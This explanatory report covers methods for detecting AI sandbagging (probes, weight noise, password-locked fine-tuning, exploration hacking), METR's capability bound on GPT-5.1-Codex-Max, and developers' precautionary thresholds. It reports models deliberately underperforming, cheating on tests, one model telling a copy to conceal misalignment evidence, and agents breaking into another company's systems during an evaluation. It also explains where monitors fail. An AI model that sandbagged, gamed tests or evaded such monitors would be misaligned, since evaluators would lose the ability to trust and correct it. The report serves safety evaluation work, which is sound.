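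The blue team relied most on prompting. It tried worked examples and 16 system prompts, including irrelevant ones such as Bible verses, expecting a sandbagger to improve more than an honest model. Honest models often improved just as much, and Cedar improved less than Yew. An 8-point gain on the hacking puzzles correctly suggested that Oak was sandbagging, but the team never found a principled way to tell whether a gain came from sandbagging.

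These failures only partly carry over to real evaluations. Unlike models trained to underperform, a model that had to work out during the test when and how to fail might reveal this in its chain of thought. It might also adapt to the evaluators' methods, which Cedar and Oak could not do. The two games together involved only ten models and one blue team, too few to estimate a detection rate.

### Measuring activity inside the network

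A linear probe is a formula that turns the activity inside a network into a score. If h is the list of numbers representing the activity at one point in the text, the score is w · h + b, where training sets the weights w and the constant b. The blue team told a model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest character, followed this instruction with true or false statements, and trained its probes on the model's activity. It then averaged the scores over each test answer. A high average suggested that the model's internal state resembled its state when pretending to be dishonest.

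The probes gave Cedar high scores on many tests, both in absolute terms and compared with the trusted model. They were arguably the best method available in the first phase, but the blue team did not trust them enough to act on their results. Double negatives and repeated answer options also triggered the probes, causing false alarms on Baobab. Maple's scores looked high against a small sample of ordinary conversations, but not against the larger, more varied sample that the researchers used later.

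The blue team checked each probe by telling the model to sandbag and seeing whether the deception score rose as accuracy fell. Oak's probe failed this check, so the team disregarded it. That was sensible, because the probe was later found to score Oak no higher when it was sandbagging than when its trigger was present. But passing this check only shows that a probe detects sandbagging on instruction, which may look different inside the network from sandbagging that training has made automatic.

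UK AISI had earlier found that deception probes performed consistently well on a small model told to sandbag, while a monitor that read only the text got worse as tasks got harder. Both performed worse when UK AISI tested them on a larger model and harder tasks. This is discouraging because the hardest tasks are usually the closest to a dangerous capability.

After the game, Taylor and colleagues tried probes trained on examples of sandbagging, which did about as well as the deception probes and also missed Oak. They also used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many features that people can try to interpret. One feature, related to admitting possible mistakes, was more active in Cedar during tests than in ordinary conversation. But in the unmodified model that Cedar came from, the most active feature during the tests was about refusing unethical requests, although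 the model had refused nothing. An auditor could have mistaken this for hidden refusal, and the researchers still disagreed about whether the method would have helped.

### Adding noise to the weights

A model's weights store both its skills and whatever makes it hold them back. Earlier research found that small random changes to the weights sometimes disrupted the sandbagging before the skills, so a sandbagging model's score rose while an honest model's usually fell. Taylor and colleagues tested this after the game by adding different amounts of noise to the weights and dividing the best score by the score without noise. A model that went from 40% to 50%, for example, would have a ratio of 1.25.

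The average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where they were not. The difference was statistically significant, but the results overlapped too much to classify a single model reliably. Part of the rise on tasks without sandbagging may be luck, since the best of several noisy results tends to be higher than the original even if the noise has no real effect. Models that had only been prompted to sandbag had ratios of about 2, so a method that works very well on prompted sandbagging may work poorly on sandbagging produced by training. Evaluators also have to repeat the test at many noise levels, which takes a lot of compute for long agent tasks.

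People who train a model to sandbag may know how evaluators will look for it, which is a problem for every kind of detector. Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* that a detector's success against a fixed sandbagging model does not show that it will catch one whose makers adapt.

### Recovering the skill by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can draw out a hidden skill even if no one has first proved that the model was hiding it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced password-locking in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* to find out when this works. They trained models of about 7 billion parameters to imitate much weaker ones unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden skills without the password.

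For tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, training on a single good solution often recovered most of the lost performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter carries little information. When explaining mistakes in code, the models improved quickly but never reached the level they showed with the password, probably because they had struggled to imitate the reference explanations.

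Training on one locked subject often unlocked others, even when each had its own password. But training on a subject that had never been locked did little to unlock the rest.

The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the examples came from a weaker model, Llama-7B, the locked models outperformed it but often stayed far below their real ability, however many examples they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues noted that Anthropic had evaluated Claude 3 partly by training it on examples from an earlier Claude, so those evaluations could have missed a hidden skill for the same reason.

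If evaluators have no good examples but can recognise a correct answer, they can use reinforcement learning. In one version, the model attempted 640 problems in each of 50 rounds, and the researchers trained it on the best 64 attempts each time. This recovered most of the hidden programming skill but worked poorly in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model so weak that it produced too few correct solutions to learn from.

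The 50 rounds amount to 32,000 attempts. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries would produce about 32 successes for the training to reinforce, but one that succeeds once in a million tries has a 97% chance of producing none. A model can keep its success rate that low by deliberately avoiding the successful approach. This is called exploration hacking, and it is the main threat to this method. Even a few mediocre examples can help. Greenblatt and colleagues found that combining examples with reinforcement learning often gave good results in fewer steps.

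The auditing game repeated the experiment on larger models. For each test, the blue team chose one transcript in which a stronger Claude model solved a problem that the suspect found difficult. It trained the suspect on that transcript many times and kept the version that improved most. Cedar then always did better than it had with its password, and the blue team correctly changed its verdict.

The team ran out of time before it could train any model on the hacking puzzles. It trained Oak on other tests instead, saw no improvement on the puzzles and wrongly became less suspicious. This fits the 2024 finding, because Oak was sandbagging only on the puzzles. After the game, training on one correct puzzle solution raised Oak's score by about 35 points. Evaluators therefore need to train a model on the same kind of task as the one where they doubt its score.

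Training models to stop refusing harmful requests did not help either. It had unlocked hidden skills in some earlier studies, but in the game it raised no model's score and often lowered performance.

The large gains were less useful for detection. Oak's password raised its puzzle score by only 13 points, so much of the 35-point gain came from something other than removing the sandbagging. Honest models improved too, and Baobab's 10-point gain on the science questions kept the blue team suspicious of it. Most models reached nearly 100% at noughts and crosses after training, because the opponent always played the same way and they could copy the winning moves.

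These false alarms matter much less when the goal is to bound a capability. If training on a few correct answers teaches a model something new, the higher score still shows what someone with fine-tuning access could get from the model. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use this kind of training now to remove possible sandbagging, whether or not they can detect it. That seems right for any capability people can demonstrate. This training would give a more useful answer than another week of reading transcripts, although it can overstate what users without fine-tuning access could do.

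The recommendation depends on three conditions. Evaluators need good demonstrations or a reliable way to score attempts, and they may have neither for open-ended research or for skills beyond those of human experts. The demonstrations must also suit the model, because training on another model's style of reasoning can disrupt its own. Most importantly, the model must not resist the training, as it might by doing well on problems it recognises as training while continuing to sandbag elsewhere.

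The password-locked models met that last condition at most weakly, because they had no goal that gave them reason to resist. Greenblatt and colleagues also found in a small experiment that models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked afterwards. Sandbagging that develops gradually during training may therefore be harder to remove than either study suggests.

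### Fine-tuning a model's beliefs about the test

Fine-tuning can also reveal whether a model is willing to sandbag. *Propensities Please* (October 2026) used synthetic documents, which are invented articles and records written as though a chosen claim were true. A model trained on enough of them tends to treat the claim as true. *Propensities Please* used them to teach the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 that a set of data-analysis questions belonged to a real dangerous-capability evaluation, and that high scores would have unwelcome consequences.

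The researchers had already told the model to sandbag in such cases. Before the training, it sandbagged on 43% of the questions that came with a note describing the evaluation, and often doubted that the note was true. After the training, it sandbagged on 96% of them and almost never expressed doubt. It never sandbagged on the same questions without the note, before or after training. Each condition had 110 to 132 attempts.

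The method needs fine-tuning access but not a readable chain of thought. It compares behaviour, so it could in principle expose a model that writes nothing about its plan. It also doesn't need a test environment so realistic that the model mistakes it for ordinary use. In the sandbagging experiment, the researchers wanted the model to believe it was being tested.

A positive result shows that the model will hold back when it believes a high score would hurt it, but does not recover the skill. The comparison also depends on the model trying when there is no note, and a model that wants to hide its hacking skills might fail when asked to break into a server, with or without the note.

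A negative result is weak evidence that the model is honest. Training on the documents may not have changed the model's beliefs, or the consequences they described may not have influenced its behaviour. The training can also damage a model's reasoning, and the researchers had to add a training step to limit this. They usually revised their invented scenarios about three times, using the model's chain of thought to find flaws. This would be harder with a model that hides its reasoning. They had first tested 13 open-weight models, looking for a natural case of a model that conceals bad behaviour when it suspects oversight, but found none that did so reliably.

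## How METR bounded GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in two weeks

On 19 November 2025, METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR worked through an API, so it could not use methods that need a model's weights. It based its capability bound on a time horizon, several checks on that figure, statements from OpenAI and a projection of the trend.

METR wanted to know whether OpenAI's models could soon make AI researchers more than ten times faster, or could manage "rogue replication", in which AI systems acquire and keep the resources they need to run without people, and evade shutdown. Either could happen inside a company before it releases a model, so METR tried to bound the capabilities of both the model it was testing and any that OpenAI might develop over the next six months.

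METR's earlier bound for GPT-5 covered "incremental" development, meaning improvements no larger than the step from o3 to GPT-5. This was somewhat circular, because any larger improvement would fall outside the definition. Using a fixed period avoids the problem, but METR still had to assume that there would be no exceptional breakthrough or increase in computation. It did not assess GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's alignment, its potential for misuse or most ways it might sabotage work at OpenAI.

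### Ten days from first access to draft

| Date in November 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 | METR gets access to an early checkpoint |
| 5 | METR gets visible reasoning for that checkpoint and sends OpenAI a list of questions |
| 7 | METR gets another checkpoint, also with visible reasoning |
| 10 | OpenAI answers the most critical questions |
| 11 | METR learns that the checkpoint of 7 November is the final one |
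| 12 | METR learns that a bug may have affected its results and that it should ideally repeat the runs |
| 14 | METR sends OpenAI a preliminary report for review |

Apart from the findings on the early checkpoint, METR gathered the published results after the bug notice. It therefore had about two days to gather new results for its preliminary report, and a week to gather them for publication. According to METR, the roughly 1,000 runs in a time-horizon evaluation should take about a day. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks, however, because software breaks, tasks need repairs and people have to review suspicious runs.

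The earlier work still helped because METR had already reviewed many of the early checkpoint's failures and found broken or ambiguous tasks. Those faults did not depend on the checkpoint.

### The measurement and how far each check moved it

METR measured a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a 95% interval of 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. The 80% horizon was about 30 minutes, compared with 26 minutes for GPT-5. The 50% result fell between the forecasts from METR's two trend lines, one with horizons doubling every seven months and the other every four months.

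METR then looked for reasons the figure might be far too low. The table's last column shows how much each change would raise the central estimate.

| Treatment | 50% time horizon | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 2h 42m (75m to 5h 50m) | None |
| Seven problematic tasks removed | 3h 28m | +28% |
| Cheating counted as success | About 3h 50m | +42% |
| Both changes | About 5h 15m (2h to 17.4h) | +94% |

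To check whether more computation would help, METR gave the model up to 32 million tokens per attempt, METR's largest budget until then. The model used the tokens productively, but its performance improved little beyond 5 million. The large budget partly made up for a missing API feature, without which METR's scaffold used more tokens per action.

METR also tried OpenAI's Codex scaffold and a simple one that summarises older parts of a long run. Both seemed to perform worse than METR's own scaffold, and the estimated horizon with Codex was under an hour. METR could not run the scaffolds on exactly the same tasks, and it had spent much less time refining the summarising scaffold than its own. The comparison is decent evidence that METR had not missed a large gain from OpenAI's standard tool, but weak evidence about what a new scaffold could achieve.

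The seven problematic tasks had unclear instructions or required something the agent lacked. METR looked for them only among failed runs, so removing them favoured the model. The same change also raised GPT-5's horizon by about 28%, so the comparison between the models still holds. But that comparison cannot show whether the suite underestimates both models, which matters when the bound is in hours.

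An AI monitor checked 385 runs for cheating and flagged 27, of which human reviewers confirmed 14. The same monitor had caught 95% of known examples of cheating by other models. Marking the 14 runs as failures lowered the upper end of the interval from about 10 hours to 6, although they made up 4% of the runs checked.

METR also needed to know whether its suite could register a much higher score. It calculated the horizon of an imaginary composite agent that matches the best real agent's result on each task. The composite's horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the problematic tasks. These figures are a rough ceiling on the horizons the suite had been shown to measure, and METR's estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was well below them. However, the composite benefits from luck because it takes the best result on each task, and some of those results may involve cheating. The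 17.4-hour upper limit in the table is also above the composite's best result, so it depends on extending the fitted curve past anything an agent had done.

As a separate check, METR tested the model on two software projects, a stargazing planner and a text adventure, that it thought would each take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. The final checkpoint made two attempts at each project and the early checkpoint made three. All ten attempts failed, though one stargazing attempt got further than GPT-5 had. If the two checkpoints are treated as one model, five failures in five attempts are still consistent with a success rate of up to 45% on each project. That is just low enough to support a 50% horizon below 20 hours.

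### Looking for sandbagging

METR thought GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could easily recognise its tasks as tests, so it reviewed 81 transcripts with visible reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance:

- **RE-Bench:** 31 transcripts of AI research tasks, 11 of them from the early checkpoint.
- **Subversion Strategy Evals:** 20 transcripts from scenarios about undermining oversight.
- **Agentic Misalignment:** 30 transcripts from scenarios in which the model could commit blackmail, leak information or let someone die. It did none of these.

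The monitor checked the 51 transcripts in the first two groups and flagged seven for sandbagging. Reviewers judged all seven false alarms. They read the other 30 transcripts themselves and found no sandbagging either.

Only the 31 RE-Bench transcripts come from a suite that METR used to measure the time horizon. The sample included nothing from HCAST, the mostly private suite that supplied 90 of the 170 tasks, probably because OpenAI had not agreed to delete what METR sent to the version with visible reasoning. METR requires such an agreement before it uses its private tasks.

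The monitor caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging. If it catches real sandbagging at the same rate, finding no confirmed case in 31 RE-Bench transcripts implies, with 95% confidence, that the model sandbagged in at most about 12% of runs. This calculation treats the runs as independent, although they cover only a few tasks. Sandbagging at that rate would not lower the model's measured time horizon much. The larger uncertainties are whether the monitor would catch deliberately hidden sandbagging as often as it caught the artificial examples, and whether the model behaved the same way on HCAST.

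METR called its evidence weak and said it was "not as confident as we'd like to be". It doubted that the review would have found direct evidence of sandbagging even if there had been any. Its conclusion relied more on the score matching the trend, OpenAI's expectations from the amount of training computation, and results on other benchmarks. METR knew of no case where similar models had hidden their general programming skills in ordinary use. It also thought the model was too unreliable to sustain a sophisticated deception, since its 80% horizon was unlikely to exceed two hours.

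METR based the two-hour figure on earlier models, so this model could not have lowered it by sandbagging. That makes the argument less circular than one that relies on the model's own failures. But it would not detect a model that was far more capable than its predecessors and sandbagged to match the expected score.

### What METR took on OpenAI's word

Some of the missing evidence was available only inside OpenAI, so METR sent OpenAI the same kind of "assurance checklist" it had introduced with GPT-5. Lucas Sato of METR later said that the published GPT-5 report left out the checklist's exact wording, and that none of the redactions affected the conclusions. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR published a summary of OpenAI's answers.

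| What OpenAI stated | Gap it helps to close | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| It had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, and no direct training pressure taught the model to hide misaligned reasoning | Concealment | Indirect pressure, or suppression that nobody intended |
| The measured capabilities fitted the trend in training computation, and there was no particular reason to expect reasoning that was harder to monitor | Concealment | A jump in the ability to deceive that OpenAI had missed |
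| It knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's core results | Elicitation and coverage | Skills that OpenAI had not tested |
| It had shared every technique or internal tool it knew to improve performance drastically | Elicitation | Smaller gains, and methods found later |
| It did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, or let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight | None directly, but it makes tampering with the evidence less likely | Mistakes in the human oversight |
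| It gave METR confidential information about the assumptions behind the projection | None directly, but it supports the 20-hour ceiling | Whether outsiders would agree |

None of the answers is about the sampling gap, which METR could address itself by making more attempts. METR's summary on monitoring refers to GPT-5's reasoning instead of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's, possibly because someone carried the wording over from the earlier checklist.

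METR assumed the statements were true and did not verify them. They are still useful, because no outsider could reconstruct a training run in ten days, and it is harder to be evasive in a specific written answer than in a general promise of openness. But several of the statements depend on what OpenAI knew, so an honest developer could give the same answers about a model that had learned to sandbag without anyone noticing.

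METR also needed OpenAI's approval for the report under a nondisclosure agreement. METR understood informally that OpenAI would review it only for confidential material, and said it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

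### Projecting six months ahead

To estimate what OpenAI might have by the following spring, METR extended the trend in three steps:

1. It randomly redrew its families of tasks, individual tasks and runs many times. Each redrawn set gave both a growth rate for OpenAI's models and a time horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.
2. It extended each growth rate from the matching time horizon, with the starting date moved back 60 days. This allowed for OpenAI having had a similarly capable model internally before the release.
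3. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile, the value that only 2.5% of the projections exceeded.

The growth rate and the current horizon are estimated together because they depend on many of the same tasks. If the selected tasks are unusually easy, the estimated horizons of several models rise at once, and combining that inflated current horizon with a growth rate from a different selection would misstate the range.

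Suppose one redrawn set gives a 4-hour horizon that doubles every 150 days. After 150 days, the projected horizon is 8 hours. Moving the start back adds 60 days of growth, so the projection becomes 4 × 2^(210/150), or 10.6 hours.

METR's actual result was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It thought most other ways of extending the trend would give less than 20 hours, and adopted 20 hours as a conservative upper bound. METR had chosen the 60-day figure before OpenAI told it anything relevant. Confidential information it received later made it more confident in the 20-hour bound, but readers can't check that part of the argument.

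The percentile reflects uncertainty about tasks and model runs, assuming the old trend continues, so it is not a 2.5% probability of a breakthrough. METR had also been making such forecasts for only about eight months.

METR then had to explain why a 20-hour horizon would be safe. At that level, an agent would fail more than half the time at programming projects that take an expert longer than 20 hours. Its 80% horizon would be about a quarter as long, so it would fail fairly often at day-long tasks. A tenfold speed-up would require people to check almost none of the agent's work. If a programmer spends 90 minutes reviewing AI-written code for a job that used to take 10 hours, the job gets done less than seven times as fast, even if the AI writes the code instantly.

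METR expected rogue replication to require much greater reliability, because agents would face people trying to detect and stop them. METR also relied on agents doing worse in real settings than on benchmarks. For example, agents that solved hour-long programming problems had made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine.

The 20-hour ceiling leaves less margin than METR's checks suggest. METR described the 5-hour-15-minute estimate, which includes both changes, as "far from concerning", but it based its projection on the standard measurement, which includes neither. If the projection rose in proportion to the central estimate, removing the problematic tasks would raise it to about 17 hours, counting the cheating as success would raise it to about 19, and making both changes would raise it to about 26. This is a rough calculation, and combining the two most favourable treatments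 is deliberately generous. But it means the ceiling depended partly on how METR scored 14 runs and on its inclusion of seven faulty tasks.

### How the projection compared with later models

The figures in this table come from METR's chart of time horizons and use its standard scoring, which counts cheating as failure.

| Model | Developer | Date METR added it | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
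| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 4 February 2026 | 6h 34m |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | 20 February 2026 | 6h 30m |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 10 April 2026 | 5h 42m |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 20 February 2026 | 11h 59m |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 15 April 2026 | 5h 50m |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | Anthropic | 8 May 2026 | At least 16h |

All three OpenAI models had time horizons less than half the projected 13 hours 25 minutes. METR has not published a time horizon for GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.4 is the latest OpenAI model with one.

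METR had changed its task suite in the meantime. It later listed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon as 2 hours 53 minutes on the old suite, instead of 2 hours 42 minutes, and 3 hours 57 minutes on the new one. Scaling the projection by the ratio between the two suites' figures raises it to about 18 hours, which puts OpenAI's models even further below the projection.

METR also corrected an error in its curve fitting on 3 March 2026. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the old method penalised steep curves, which made the fitted curves too shallow and lengthened the estimated 50% horizons of strong models. The correction lowered recent models' results by up to 20%, so the projection may have started from a figure that was slightly too high.

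These are central estimates, and a model's true horizon could be higher. Claude Opus 4.5's upper limit was 2.3 times its central estimate. If the same ratio held for GPT-5.2, its upper limit was about 15 hours, which is above the original projection but below the rescaled one.

An article credited to Smith on gentic.news, which the site labels as AI-generated, puts GPT-5.4 at about 5.7 hours under standard scoring and 13 hours with cheating counted as success. If the second figure is right, it almost reaches the original projection, and much of the forecast's apparent success depends on counting cheating as failure. The comparison is not like-for-like, because the projection started from a score that counted cheating as failure.

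METR's projection covered only OpenAI's models and would have been a poor guide to other companies' models. Claude Opus 4.6 nearly reached the projected 13 hours 25 minutes in February, although its estimate falls to 7 hours 11 minutes on METR's private tasks alone. Mythos Preview passed the original projection and may also have passed the rescaled projection of 18 hours or METR's 20-hour ceiling.

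OpenAI's internal models are harder to judge. METR's projection allowed for OpenAI having a model similar to GPT-5.6 Sol 60 days before METR published its evaluation in June 2026. If it did, that model existed in late April. Its time horizon would have been 11.3 hours under standard scoring, which is below the ceiling, but far above the ceiling if METR had excluded the attempts that involved cheating or counted them as successes.

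The assumption that OpenAI's models would stay on trend seems to have held for those METR measured. The assumption that benchmark scores overstate real usefulness held up less well. To support its bound, METR had cited its early-2025 trial, in which AI tools made experienced developers 19% slower (*Progress Report*, 2025). By February 2026, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described newer models as materially speeding up developers. The true gain was probably larger than measured, because some developers refused to take part or withheld tasks where they expected AI to help most. The speed-up is still far from tenfold, but it reduces the safety margin.

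### Where the method fails for a more capable model

As models improve, the projection will quickly stop supporting METR's argument. From a 16-hour horizon, six months of growth plus the 60-day shift would give about 35 hours if horizons double every seven months, and 64 hours if they double every four. METR could no longer argue that the horizon would stay below 20 hours, even before allowing for measurement error. It would need to show that a much longer horizon was safe, or replace the time horizon with evidence more directly related to the harm in question.

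Measuring the starting point would also be harder. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take people 16 hours or more. The composite-agent check was reassuring in November because GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored well below the composite, but a model that solves nearly every task would itself score close to the maximum. How METR treated cheating had little effect on its conclusion in November but largely determined its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol. Evaluators also cannot assume that extra computation will add little beyond 5 million tokens, because newer models have kept improving on hacking tasks at ten times that budget.

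The case against sandbagging weakens for similar reasons. METR argued that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was too unreliable to deceive METR well and that models were generally bad at hiding complex reasoning. A more reliable model with better control over its reasoning would undermine both points, and a clean review of 81 transcripts would be much weaker evidence. The argument would have to rely more on the developer's assurances, but OpenAI's statements about hidden reasoning also depend on its ability to detect that reasoning.

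OpenAI's reports about GPT-5.6 Sol included attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR (2026) considered it "impossible to validate in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation paradigm" that further training was not just teaching models to evade monitoring, because validating this requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

METR had already begun planning for such access. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) proposed assessing each company periodically, using capability tests, trend projections, real-world evidence and information requested from the company. The four-company pilot followed in February 2026. However, even a longer assessment with deeper access needs tasks that the best models fail.

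## How developers and regulators act on what was not ruled out

When tests leave open whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, the developer can treat the threshold as crossed and add the required safeguards. It can set a lower warning level and start preparing when a model reaches that level. It can also release the model to a few customers first, retest it on a schedule, or hold it back and keep testing. Developers often combine these responses, and each has a downside if the model turns out to be harmless.

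| Response | Cost if the model is harmless | What can still go wrong if it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the threshold as crossed | Needless safeguards that block some legitimate work | The safeguards fail |
| Set a warning level below the threshold | Work on safeguards that nobody needs yet | A new model jumps past both levels between tests |
| Restrict or stage the release | Researchers and defenders wait for access | Someone with early access misuses it |
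| Retest on a schedule | Repeated testing | The capability goes unnoticed until the next test |
| Delay and keep testing | Lost revenue and lost benefits to users | Staff keep using the model inside the company |

Let p be the probability that the model has the dangerous capability, H the harm that safeguards would prevent if it does, and C their cost if it doesn't. Safeguards are worth adding when

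pH > (1 − p)C.

In the earlier example of a model that might be hiding its hacking skills, p never fell below 9.1%, however often the model failed. At that probability, safeguards are worthwhile if H is more than ten times C. Catastrophic harms easily meet that condition. But the developer bears much of C and other people bear most of H, so the developer has an incentive to favour low estimates of p.

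OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release, with the largest planned training run still on hold. New monitoring used roughly 20% as much computation as the model activity it covered. OpenAI took these precautions partly because it was uncertain about GPT-6 Astra's hacking skills and partly because, in July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking evaluation had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

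Safeguards also burden users. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. For customers who use the API, a false alarm stops a task outright. Some of this friction also reduces safety, because a security team that can't use the model may leave a flaw for an attacker to find.

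### Precautionary decisions

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer, as High in biology and chemistry, even though it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had announced stronger safeguards and more testing a month earlier, as its models approached the threshold, so much of the preparation was already under way.

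In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Safety experts claimed that OpenAI had failed to add the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated. OpenAI therefore took a precautionary approach to the model's hacking skills but decided which safeguards to use with an inability argument about its autonomy, so the precautionary label did little.

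In May 2025, Anthropic made a decision like the one on ChatGPT agent when it released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards, even though it had not established that the model needed them. Unlike with earlier models, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 would significantly help someone with basic technical training make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Google uses an alert threshold to warn that a model may be nearing a dangerous level of capability. When Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the threshold for cyberattacks in 2025, Google tested more often and sped up its work on safeguards, although it judged that the model had not reached the dangerous level.

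OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity requires much more capability than its High threshold. A model reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems and develop working exploits for them, all without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

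OpenAI ruled out this level for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, after running the model for days against widely used, hardened software, including browsers, with large computing budgets and a program that verified its results. Sol found credible memory flaws and sometimes gained partial control, but it never produced a complete working exploit. Its main weakness was deciding which leads deserved more effort. In separate tests by the security company Irregular, Sol solved none of the nine hardest challenges. By the zero-success formula, this result is still consistent with an ability to solve up to 28% of such challenges.

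On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It tightened the isolation of test environments, began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, and paused internal uses that did not meet the new security requirements. Axios noted in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until the right safeguards were in place.

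By 1 September, OpenAI had direct evidence that Astra could find and exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into exploits. OpenAI suspected that some answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better than Sol on this test, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. OpenAI then designated it Critical.

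### Margins and retesting in the frameworks

OpenAI has turned its precautionary practice into a written rule. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with California's frontier AI law and the EU's Code of Practice, OpenAI treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in use. It adds "appropriate safety margins" and says it has treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule out that they were. Its rules for accepting risk don't specify the size of the margin and leave the decision to "a holistic judgment". This lets OpenAI respond to evidence that no formula anticipated, but it gives a regulator little to check the decision against.

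The framework also includes exploratory levels for losing control of a model. At the middle level, a model can reliably evade detection across many kinds of evaluation. At the highest level, monitoring cannot reliably show whether the model is evading human control. It makes sense to treat concealment as a dangerous capability, but a model at the highest level could also hide the evidence that it had reached that level. This part of the framework would therefore not be much use unless OpenAI acted at the middle level or earlier.

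The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's broader internal policy, dropped the Low and Medium levels and kept High and Critical. The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* acknowledges that the lower levels no longer restricted anything, but argues that they helped people see how close a model was to danger. The new version also added reports on safeguards, which OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews alongside the capability findings. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would revise the framework again. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* points out that in July the company had dissolved the team responsible for the framework.

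Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, called for tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in method. It also called for a sixfold safety buffer between the level that triggers a warning and the level at which a model becomes dangerous. If those levels were 100 and 600 units of effective compute, a test at 99 units would find nothing, but the next test, at 396, would trigger the warning before the model became dangerous. If the buffer were smaller than the interval between tests, a model could pass both levels before it was tested again.

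The 2023 policy also called for tests every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months in October 2024. Google's original Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Both companies have since revised their policies.

Recent progress suggests that even three months is a long time. Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance* reports that OpenAI's success rate on capture-the-flag puzzles rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. At that rate, about 16 percentage points a month, a 20-point margin would last just over five weeks. The gain came from newer models, so the calculation applies to a developer's best model at any given time, not to a single model. OpenAI reported that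 it had ruled out the Critical level for Sol, and only 29 days later it announced that it could not do so for Astra.

### How late tests detect a new capability

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of the delay between a capability's arrival and its detection. It places all dangers on one scale, y. The true level of the most capable AI system, y_t, rises over time. The evaluators' estimate, ŷ, is the highest level at which the system has passed a test, so it is a lower bound on y_t.

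A function r(y), the test sensitivity, describes how readily the tests detect danger at level y. Any test for a level that the system has not reached fails automatically. The probability that the estimate is still no higher than y is then

F(y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrated from y to y_t.

If the threshold is y* and the sensitivity above it is a constant k, the chance that evaluators have detected the crossing is 1 − exp(−k(y_t − y*)). The formula excludes tests for lower levels, because passing them does not show that a system has crossed the threshold.

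In the illustration, the scale runs to 10, the threshold is 5, and the true level rises by one step per period. One set of tests is four times as sensitive as the other. The more sensitive set detects the crossing after 0.5 periods on average, and the less sensitive set after 1.5. Sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 reproduce these results.

| Steps past the threshold | Chance of detection, sensitivity 2 | Sensitivity 0.5 | Sensitivity 0.5, falling to 0.1 after one step |
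|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63% | 22% | 22% |
| 1 | 86% | 39% | 39% |
| 2 | 98% | 63% | 45% |
| 5 | Over 99.9% | 92% | 59% |

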